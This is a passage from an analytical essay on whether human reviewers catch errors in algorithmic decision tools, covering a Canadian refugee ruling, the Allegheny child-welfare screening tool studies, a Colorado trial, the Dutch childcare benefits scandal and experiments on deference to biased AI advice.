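A judge could have resolved Adé's case by comparing the letter with her application. The same method works for any error visible in the reasons, whatever its cause. On 3 November 2026, in *Horvath v. Canada*, the Federal Court overturned a tribunal's decision to remove a man's refugee status. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal had quoted a Federal Court ruling to show that criminal harassment is a serious crime, but the quotation did not exist. Justice Grant said it was "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about.

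There is no evidence that AI caused the error, though it may look like a typical AI mistake. The tribunal directs its members not to use AI in their decisions, and the man's own lawyer blames carelessness with a large amount of case law. The court sent the case back without needing to determine whether AI was responsible.

Short, standardised reasons give a judge much less to compare with the file. Suppose a caseworker refuses two study permit applications without reading either file, and tells both applicants in the same sentence that their proposed studies do not fit their career plans. The first applicant had sent a detailed plan linking the course to her business. The second had sent two vague lines and a letter from his employer. The first will probably win in court, as Mehrara did. The second will probably lose, because the sentence fits his two lines and the court presumes that the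 caseworker read the file. A careful caseworker might also have refused him, but might instead have opened the employer's letter and found the explanation there.

Risk indicators are even harder to detect. Ziaie told New Canadian Media that she had seen them mentioned in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. She worries that a flag leads caseworkers to look for reasons to refuse. If it does, they will cite the applicant's savings or family ties in the refusal letter, and the court will review those reasons.

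*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of *Mehrara* on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, argues that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision. It recommends access-to-information requests and changes to the law instead of litigation. These seem right for learning how the department uses its tools in general, but no request can recover Chinook notes that the department deleted on the day the caseworker wrote them.

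Fuller reasons would help more applicants. The department now sends the officer's decision note with most refusals. It started with temporary residence in July 2025 and added permanent residence in May 2026, three months after it refused Adé (*Explaining application refusals* (2025)). An applicant can check the note against what she sent in. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal Court remits case* reports that the government can't make up for thin reasons later through its lawyers' arguments. But even a full note doesn't show what the officer read.

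The Federal Court has been stricter with lawyers who use AI. In *Hussein* (2025 FC 1060), which Karas also discusses, a lawyer filed submissions citing cases that an AI research tool had made up. The court held that lawyers must disclose their use of such tools and that a human must verify the output. The court could check the lawyer's work by looking up the cases, but to check the assurance in Adé's letter, a judge would need the generated text and a record of how the officer checked it. No known ruling requires the department to keep either.

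## Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania who overrode wrong scores

A Canadian judge usually can't tell from a refusal letter whether the officer checked what the software supplied. Researchers had better evidence in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Because of a software fault, child-welfare staff there saw thousands of wrong risk scores, which researchers could later compare with the right ones.

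### From the phone call to the decision

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about a child, a caseworker known as a call screener takes the report and looks up the family in county records. The county must investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. For reports of neglect and other risks, Pennsylvania law lets the county choose whether to investigate or dismiss them, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016, is meant to help with that choice.

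The first version combined two statistical models. One estimated how likely someone was to report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the report. The other estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. Both used hundreds of facts from public records, such as earlier reports, criminal history, mental health treatment and welfare benefits. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen displayed the family's highest score.

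Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The caseworker gathers information, judges the risk to the child and recommends whether to investigate.
2. The caseworker runs the tool and passes the report and the score to a supervisor.
3. The supervisor reads both and makes the final decision.

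If a child's foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag. The county could then dismiss the report only if a supervisor approved the dismissal and documented the reasons. Staff could freely disregard scores below 18.

### Wrong scores on the screen

Suppose a teacher reports that a seven-year-old keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. The county has received two earlier reports about his family, but the tool's database query wrongly returns zero. The screen therefore shows a score of 12 with no flag, instead of 18 with a flag. The caseworker can still find both reports in the county's records.

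Faulty zeros of this kind affected the tool from its launch until December 2017. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used them to study whether staff followed the displayed scores. They analysed 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate and those about families already under investigation. For each report after the launch, they had both the displayed score and a corrected score calculated later. If staff simply followed the displayed score, reports with the same one would be investigated equally often, whether it was right or wrong.

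The three researchers first checked that staff were paying attention to the tool, since people who ignore a score can't be misled by it. The county investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after the tool's launch, probably because it had no capacity for more, but its choice of reports changed. Among reports whose corrected score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

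Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff nevertheless investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. The home visits suggest that the difference was justified. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

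The pattern was weaker in the other direction, when the screen showed a flag by mistake. Staff investigated 57 per cent of these reports, compared with 66 per cent of all reports that showed a flag.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a longer analysis under the same main title in 2022. It covers 12,680 reports from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. The later group shows how common the wrong scores were:

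| Score on the screen | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 53% |
| Correct | 2,458 | 22% |
| Too high | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, and only a tenth of the scores were off by more than five points. But the errors left 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag without one. Only 41 reports had a flag they should not have had.

The errors were also not random, which complicates the comparison. A faulty zero can erase history only for families that have one, so understated scores probably belonged disproportionately to families with long files. Daniel's caseworker might recommend an investigation because the teacher sounds alarmed, without noticing that 12 is the wrong number, and the county would visit his home just as it would if the caseworker had caught the error. The figures therefore show that staff did not blindly follow the scores on the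 screen, but they do not show that staff recognised the errors.

To allow for some of this, the 2022 analysis compares reports with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the caseworker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was right. For example, if staff investigated 50 per cent of correctly scored reports, they would investigate about 63 per cent of comparable reports with scores that were too low. Once investigated, families whose scores had been too low also had 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. Staff were evidently using something other than the score to identify families who needed attention.

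Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where a supervisor had to approve a dismissal. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and the investigations that followed seemed less likely to lead to services. But with only 41 such reports, the doubling could be due to chance. Staff may have gone along with a mistaken flag because they trusted it, or because they wanted to avoid the extra work of rejecting it, as officials using the Home Office's enforcement tool might. Better training could help with misplaced trust, but only an easier procedure would help if staff were avoiding the extra work.

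There is good evidence that these caseworkers caught cases the tool had missed, but little evidence on whether they overrode its false alarms, which would matter more to a family that the county investigated for no good reason.

Introducing the tool clearly changed which families the county investigated, so it is puzzling that staff investigated reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these reports still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest that the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history in general. Either explanation would mean that the tool influenced decisions partly by changing what staff looked at.

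The fault lasted about 16 months despite the overrides. The screen showed only a number, so a caseworker who disagreed with it could not see that an input was missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that displaying the inputs might have exposed the problem, but that it might also have made matters worse, because staff who trusted the list might have stopped opening the records.

### What the caseworkers knew

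A useful override requires information from a source other than the model's output. Daniel's caseworker has two such sources. The county's records contain the correct value where the model received a zero, and the teacher's call contains facts the model never received.

Cheng and colleagues saw how staff used such information when they visited the office in July 2021 to observe and interview nine caseworkers and four supervisors. One caseworker complained that the score would not reflect an allegation even if it was "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids." Another was handling a report alleging that a mother withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool rated the risk as low, but the caseworker wanted an investigation because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

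In another case, a judge had asked the county to look into the family of a child in juvenile detention. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the score was 20. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because the child was already in custody and a home visit would achieve nothing. The score may have been a good estimate of the family's long-term risk, but the caseworker was deciding whether an investigation would help now. Counting this override as a mistake would make little sense, even if the score was accurate.

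Some reasons for overriding scores were more general. Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they could afford private ones. They had a point, because the county does not receive a private therapist's records. But it is hard to guess how any single record affects a score. The county has replied that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families.

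Caseworkers can easily use a general objection to the model against any score they dislike. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When a score contradicted their own view, they were unlikely to change their decision, and they explained the difference by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and lacked context. Wildeman found no principled resistance to the tool.

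These explanations closely resemble the ones in Allegheny, where the overrides often seem to have been right. The resemblance is a reason not to judge an override by how sensible its explanation sounds. A supervisor can check a claim about one case, such as "The child is already in custody", but "It relies too much on history" applies to almost every score such a model produces, including the accurate ones.

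### Racial disparities with and without human decisions

Cheng and colleagues also compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule that left the decision to the tool. Under that rule, the county would have investigated every report scoring 15 or more and dismissed the rest. In their original paper, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 20 percentage points under the rule and 9 under the staff's actual decisions.

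Shortly before the paper appeared, the county sent the researchers better data, which removed errors in how it had identified children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
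|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up, but the table shows that staff reduced the disparity only relative to what it would have been if the county had handed the decision to the tool, which it never did. Compared with the staff's own earlier decisions, the gap hardly changed.

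Staff investigated about 47 per cent of these Black and white children but would have investigated about 59 per cent under the hypothetical rule, so the two results are not quite comparable. Fogliato and colleagues held the number of investigations constant. In their data, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 15 points between reports involving Black children and other reports, compared with 9 points when staff used it. Human decisions still narrowed the gap, but by less than the comparison with the hypothetical rule suggests.

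Researchers disagree about whether introducing the tool made the county's decisions more equal. Fogliato and colleagues found a 9-point gap both before and after. Rittenhouse (2026) concluded that the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home, apparently while improving welfare for both groups. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, since one group may need more help.

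Most of the staff interviewed did not describe narrowing the gap as a goal. One supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome." Black families in the county tend to have longer public records, so staff who discounted old records would dismiss more high-scoring reports about Black children even if they never considered race. But five caseworkers deliberately allowed for bias in who gets reported. One described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had not reported the family in five years. The caseworker thought this was because the boy was white.

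The corrected data also reversed the comparison of accuracy. In the original paper, the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. In the new analysis, staff using the tool were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from either comparison. Accuracy here means agreement with later events, such as a removal or a new report, and the decision to investigate affects those events. A child whom the county never visits is less likely to enter foster care, whatever the conditions at home.

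### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies rely on a fault that produced wrong scores and on comparisons over time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in a large Colorado county with a similar tool from the same developers. The experiment covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. A random draw decided whether staff could see a family's scores, and a family reported again stayed in the same group.

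Teams of about five caseworkers met each weekday morning. They read out the report of the call, and then one of them, usually the supervisor, looked up the score. It ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The model based the score mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation. The team then discussed the report until everyone agreed on what to do. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

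Grimon and Mills measured results using statewide hospital records, a strength of the trial because the agency's decisions do not directly determine whether a child breaks an arm. Their index of harm, which combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.10). Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children.

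This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. None of the six shows a clear effect on its own at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The researchers also found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, but the trial was too small to rule one out.

Teams that saw the score seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores, rather than following the score. They investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without it, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. When teams had seen the score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when teams had not, and the children whom teams dismissed came to somewhat less harm later.

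The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills infer that staff spent less effort piecing together a family's history and could pay more attention to what had changed. The benefit came mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. A team discussing Daniel might spend less time counting old reports and more time asking why he had started coming to school hungry this month.

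The law did not allow the algorithm to decide cases alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated this by selecting the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores for investigation. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better than the teams that could see the score, though the difference could have been due to chance. It would also have selected far more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did. The trial seems to have narrowed the gap between Black children and others with low scores, but the evidence is weak because the sample included only 170 Black children.

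Wildeman's caseworkers rarely changed their decisions to match a score. The Colorado teams did not simply change theirs to match either, yet the children there seem to have been better off. An agency that pressed its staff to agree with the score more often could therefore lose this benefit.

### How far the result travels

Many agencies could face the same choice. A 2021 survey by the American Civil Liberties Union found that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). But conditions in Allegheny were unusually favourable to human review.

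The caseworkers had evidence of their own because they had spoken to the caller and could open the records behind the score. Nevada's referees also have their own evidence, but a British asylum caseworker who reads only the summary does not. The kind of error also affected whether the caseworkers could catch it. A caseworker can easily make up for a missing count of earlier reports when the reports are on another screen. But if an earlier report about Daniel's family had been filed under the wrong name, both the model and the caseworker would have missed it.

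Many of the staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a family from the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The question matters more now, because by 2026 the office had used the tool for ten years and presumably had far fewer staff who had worked without it. Caseworkers there also discussed difficult reports across their cubicles, and a supervisor read each one, so they had more help than an official who works through a queue of drafts alone.

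The biggest difference from the systems in Nevada and Britain is that the tool produces a number and no text. A caseworker who disagrees with a 12 can just recommend an investigation, but a referee who disagrees with a draft ruling has to rewrite it. A 12 also contains no argument that could win the caseworker over, as a fluent draft might. And under the standard procedure in Allegheny, the caseworker makes a recommendation before running the tool. The Allegheny results are therefore no evidence that people catch errors in a draft they read before forming a view. (Survey experiments, in which officials judge invented cases, can test some of these conditions separately.)

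### The tool today

Allegheny County was still using the tool in late October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. The county's 2024 paper defines it more exactly, as the estimated probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home. Many harmed children's cases never reach a judge, and a removal depends partly on whether the county investigated. A caseworker who reads the score as a measure of harm may therefore give it too much weight.

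A second version replaced the original in late 2018. It uses birth records instead of welfare benefits as a predictor. It also introduced a "low-risk protocol", which makes dismissal the default for some reports unless a supervisor overrides it. The caseworker with the report about psychiatric medicine was handling one of these reports.

This weakens the case for applying the older findings to the present tool. In 2016 and 2017, when staff caught understated scores, they could investigate a low-scoring family without asking for an exception. The slight sign of automation bias appeared where staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's recommendation, and under the protocol they now face a similar obstacle when they want to investigate. If another fault gave Daniel a very low score, his caseworker could still find the earlier reports, but would have to persuade a supervisor to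 depart from the default. The county could test the effect by having a second team, without seeing the scores, review a random sample of the reports dismissed under the protocol.

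## Dutch experiments on whether officials follow algorithmic advice

Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims for the tax administration did not know a claim's score or why a risk model had selected it, whereas Allegheny's call screeners could see a family's score and open the records behind it. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal surrounding these benefits in January 2021. The next month, two researchers asked 1,345 civil servants to make a staffing decision with the help of an algorithm. They had already run the experiment twice with ordinary citizens.

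### How the risk model picked claims

About 583,000 Dutch households get an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The tax administration's benefits department pays it in advance, relying on what parents report, and takes back any excess later. In 2013 the department introduced a model to find faulty claims before the money went out. Two official documents describe it: Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a junior finance minister's letter to parliament. The process had five steps:

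1. Staff trained the model on thousands of earlier claims that officials had found to be right or wrong.
2. Every month, the model compared new claims, and changes to existing ones, with these examples. It used several dozen indicators, such as income, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare provider.
3. Each claim received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2.
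4. The highest-scoring claims went to caseworkers. For childcare this meant about 100 a month, though the number depended on how many staff were free.
5. The caseworker checked the claim against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. Meanwhile the first payment, or the increase the parent had asked for, had to wait.

Suppose Nadia, a single mother with a Moroccan passport and an income of €18,000, asks for more childcare hours because she has found a second job. Her claim scores 0.9. The caseworker can see her hours, income and nationality, but not the score or the indicators behind it.

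Her nationality raised that score because, until October 2018, one indicator counted against applicants who were not Dutch. The Ministry of Finance said it used the indicator because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality, and because a gang had recently used Bulgarians' names to collect benefits. The data protection authority found the indicator discriminatory, and unnecessary because less intrusive information would have been enough.

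According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the model did not treat dual nationality as a risk, contrary to many accounts of the scandal, because it counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch. But the department unlawfully kept data on second nationalities. Staff, like the model, singled out foreigners by using applicants' nationality when they investigated organised fraud, which the authority also found discriminatory.

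The deputy national ombudsman had questioned the indicator as early as 2013, and concluded that the department's risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The indicator stayed for five more years. The department dropped it only when it no longer helped to predict mistakes, partly because the model had by then seen many correct claims from people who were not Dutch. (The department retrained the model on claims the model itself had picked, mixed with some that staff had chosen at random.)

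Nadia might have scored highly even without that indicator. People without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare claims, but so were single parents, families with several children in childcare and households with incomes below €20,000. The ministry attributes this partly to poorer families receiving the largest allowances, but could not rule out bias.

### What the caseworkers could correct

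One argument for hiding the score is that a caseworker who doesn't know a claim scored 0.9 can't defer to the number. The blind comparison in the Copenhagen proposal is based on the same idea. But Nadia's caseworker had no reason to object, because the caseworker couldn't see that Nadia's nationality had helped to get her file selected. The file's arrival also hinted that something was wrong with it. The bias was in whose files were selected, which is hard to notice one file at a time. The ministry admits that the department regularly evaluated how the model worked technically but did not think enough about its overall results until late 2019, when the department stopped using it.

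Careful checking could do harm too. The rules were so strict that a small mistake could greatly affect a family's entitlement. If Nadia failed to send a receipt, or the department lost it, she could wrongly lose part of her allowance. Some new applicants waited months for their first payment. The department had hoped to prevent large repayment demands by catching mistakes early, but the Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the checks often led to them. Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), many faced financial ruin, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result.

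Officials accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The model can account for only some of these cases. At 100 childcare claims a month, it would have sent caseworkers about 7,900 between April 2013 and October 2019. Many of the other cases presumably came from the fraud investigations and end-of-year checks, for which the department did not use the model.

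Establishing who was responsible took years. In July 2017 the tax administration told the data protection authority that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. In April 2019 the benefits department's director conceded that this information was incorrect or incomplete. A parliamentary committee later found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (Dutch News, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). The cabinet resigned a month after that finding.

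The authority fined the ministry €2.75 million, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The finance minister was legally responsible for the department's use of personal data, and neither this responsibility nor the fine depended on who had checked a particular file.

The courts had not stopped the harm either. The head of the Council of State's judicial division, the highest court for such cases, told a later inquiry that it had long been unaware that the repayments were ruining families. The tax administration had always reported that it would arrange a payment plan (NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023)). In June 2026, sources close to the compensation scheme said that at least 20,000 recipients had not really been victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly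 compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)).

### Three teachers and two kinds of evidence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call the scandal a textbook example of algorithmic bias meeting human bias. That seems fair, but the caseworkers never saw a score, so the scandal can't show how far officials follow one. The paper's experiments test this directly.

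Participants played members of a Dutch school board, on which parents and other lay people can sit. The board had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Participants read that the score was 95 per cent accurate. They were randomly assigned to be told that either a machine-learning algorithm or consultants had produced it.

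The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written assessment, and in one version of the task she had the best. Participants could follow the score and dismiss her, or follow the assessments and dismiss someone else. The idea for the task came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record.

The table shows how many participants followed the score. The odds ratio is the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the consultants, so a value above 1 would mean more deference to the algorithm.

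| Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58–1.58) |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75–1.80) |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34–0.83) |

Citizens followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. For the first two groups combined, the odds ratio was 1.07 (interval 0.77 to 1.48). If 10.5 per cent of people follow consultants, that interval is consistent with about 8 to 15 per cent following an algorithm, so a modest automation bias could have gone unnoticed. The civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

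### Deference the experiment could miss

Comparing algorithmic advice with human advice cannot detect equal deference to both. If every participant had followed the score no matter who produced it, the two groups would have looked identical, and the comparison would have shown no automation bias. But most participants did not follow the score. In every group, at least 77 per cent dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher far less often than the third of the time expected from random choice.

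It is less clear that participants were right to override the score. A board member who believed the claim of 95 per cent accuracy had a good reason to follow it, and nobody said how reliable the human resources officer was. Overriding the score could have reflected good judgement, unwarranted distrust of numbers or deference to the officer. Because the teachers were fictional, the decisions cannot be checked against their later performance, whereas in Allegheny the researchers could compare wrong scores with corrected ones.

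Participants saw the score and the written assessment side by side in a short table, whereas Samuel's caseworker, in the British asylum example, would have had to look through 50 pages to find the fact that contradicted the summary. The experiment therefore tests whether people follow bad advice when the opposing evidence is in front of them. It does not test whether they stop looking for such evidence once they have the advice, a common mistake that the layout of the task made impossible.

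Each participant also made only one decision, with no queue of other cases and no deadline. The best evidence for automation bias comes from fields such as aviation, where people have used mostly reliable equipment for years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials could become more deferential as they gain experience with systems that perform well. Senator Daly feared that people in Nevada would get comfortable with the score, but participants in the experiment had no time to do so.

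### A Moroccan surname

In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname and others saw "El Amrani", a common name among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. If people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, more participants would dismiss El Amrani than the teacher with the Dutch surname. This part of the analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

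| Who followed whose score | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Citizens, both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both combined | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Among the 792 citizens, the odds of dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher were 1.5 times as high when she had the Moroccan name. This is the experiments' evidence for selective adherence, and it is fairly weak. The confidence interval runs from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes 1, or no effect. The result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because the prediction was registered in advance, but the two-sided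 p-value is 0.083. About 14 more participants dismissed El Amrani than would have done so at the rate for the Dutch-named teacher. Among participants who correctly recalled the details of the task, the difference was slightly smaller and was not significant even on a one-sided test.

Almost all of the difference came from participants given the consultants' score. Among those given the algorithm's score, El Amrani's name added only one percentage point. This contrast could be due to chance (p = 0.147), so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combine the two groups and conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. They had expected an algorithm to make it worse, by giving people a seemingly neutral excuse for prejudice, but found no sign of that. Taken alone, however, the figures for the algorithm provide almost no evidence of selective adherence.

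### Civil servants after the scandal

Civil servants did the opposite and dismissed El Amrani less often than a Dutch-named teacher with the same score (odds ratio 0.57, interval 0.35 to 0.91). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination and bad algorithms. A third of the participants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, and many criticised it. The 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm nearly as often as the consultants (6.9 against 8.8 per cent).

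The explanation is plausible but unproven, because nobody had given civil servants the task before the discrimination scandal. The third experiment also differed from the second in several other ways. Its participants were older, averaging 55, and fewer than 30 per cent were women. All of them saw the version in which the lowest-scoring teacher had the best written assessment, which made dismissing her harder to justify. The invitations came from a government-owned survey panel, weeks after the scandal had brought down the cabinet. The survey was anonymous, but some participants may have guessed its purpose and answered accordingly. The results for participants who had not heard of public algorithms don't settle the matter, because the group was small and also leaned slightly away from the algorithm.

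If the scandal did make officials more careful, it is unknown how long the effect lasted. Public bodies seem to have learned less from it. According to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024), the data protection authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed".

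### Evidence from working officials

Practitioners have also rarely described themselves as deferring to algorithms. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in Britain and the United States about three tools that flagged or scored families at risk. Nine combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with some counted in two groups. The one who deferred said she would investigate at once if the tool raised five flags about a child, even though she knew the child and had seen no cause for concern. Snow thinks this may have been caution rather than trust in the tool. Nobody described dropping a worrying case because of a low score.

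The sample is small, and five of the 13 people were not yet using the tool they discussed. The findings also rely on self-reports, as the Home Office's interviews did. They are more useful for understanding why people accept or reject advice. Some of the 13 were comfortable with the tool because it usually confirmed what they already thought, and one distrusted it because some scores "just really didn't make sense" to her. This is selective adherence based on professional belief instead of ethnic stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen reported the same tendency among front-line officials in 2023, in a study that Gaudeul and colleagues cite in the work described below. Selective adherence is hard to avoid entirely because an experienced caseworker's doubts about a score are sometimes right, as they often were in Allegheny.

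Unlike the decisions about the fictional teachers, those made by judges in Kentucky had real consequences. In 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that releases rose at first but returned almost to their old level within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low score for a white defendant and to override a similar one for a Black defendant. Because this evidence comes from court records, other differences between the cases may have contributed to the results.

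### Advice that discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the effects of biased advice. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

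A third of the participants decided without AI advice. Another third had advice from an AI the researchers call "fair", which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from an AI that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow the AI's advice very often, and they followed the fair AI and the discriminatory one equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the advice still changed the results. People who decided without AI advice slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

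Advice can have this effect without anyone following it blindly, because it pushes every choice slightly in the same direction. Suppose it tips five in every 100 choices between a man and a woman towards the man. Over 1,000 such choices, women would lose 50 jobs, even though nearly all the reviewers could truthfully say they had made up their own minds. A high override rate would not reveal the problem and might even look like proof of independent review.

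Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. Part of this is automatic, since a manager who prefers men will often make the same choice as an AI that prefers men without looking at its advice. Comparing choices made with an AI to choices made alone is a better test, and participants' preferences did not affect their choices more when they had an AI. As in the teacher experiment, the AI did not remove people's biases, but there is no sign that it strengthened them.

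Overriding the advice also seems to have cost participants money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, calculated how they would have done if they had always followed it:

| Average result of the applicants | Discriminatory AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums, applicants chosen | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Correct sums, applicants the AI recommended | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |
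| Loan points repaid, applicants chosen | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
| Loan points repaid, applicants the AI recommended | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

Those who decided alone did no better than picking applicants at random. The AIs' advantage is probably smaller than it looks, though, because both were trained on data from the same 528 people they were grading. The table also shows that discrimination was profitable, since participants would have earned the most by following the biased AI. In later interviews, the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

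The Joint Research Centre concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination (EU Policy Lab, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, 2025). The experiment supports this conclusion for people whose pay depends on the result. Officials who decide on benefits rarely earn more by refusing people, but a target for clearing cases or recovering money could have an effect similar to that of pay.

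### From scores to drafts

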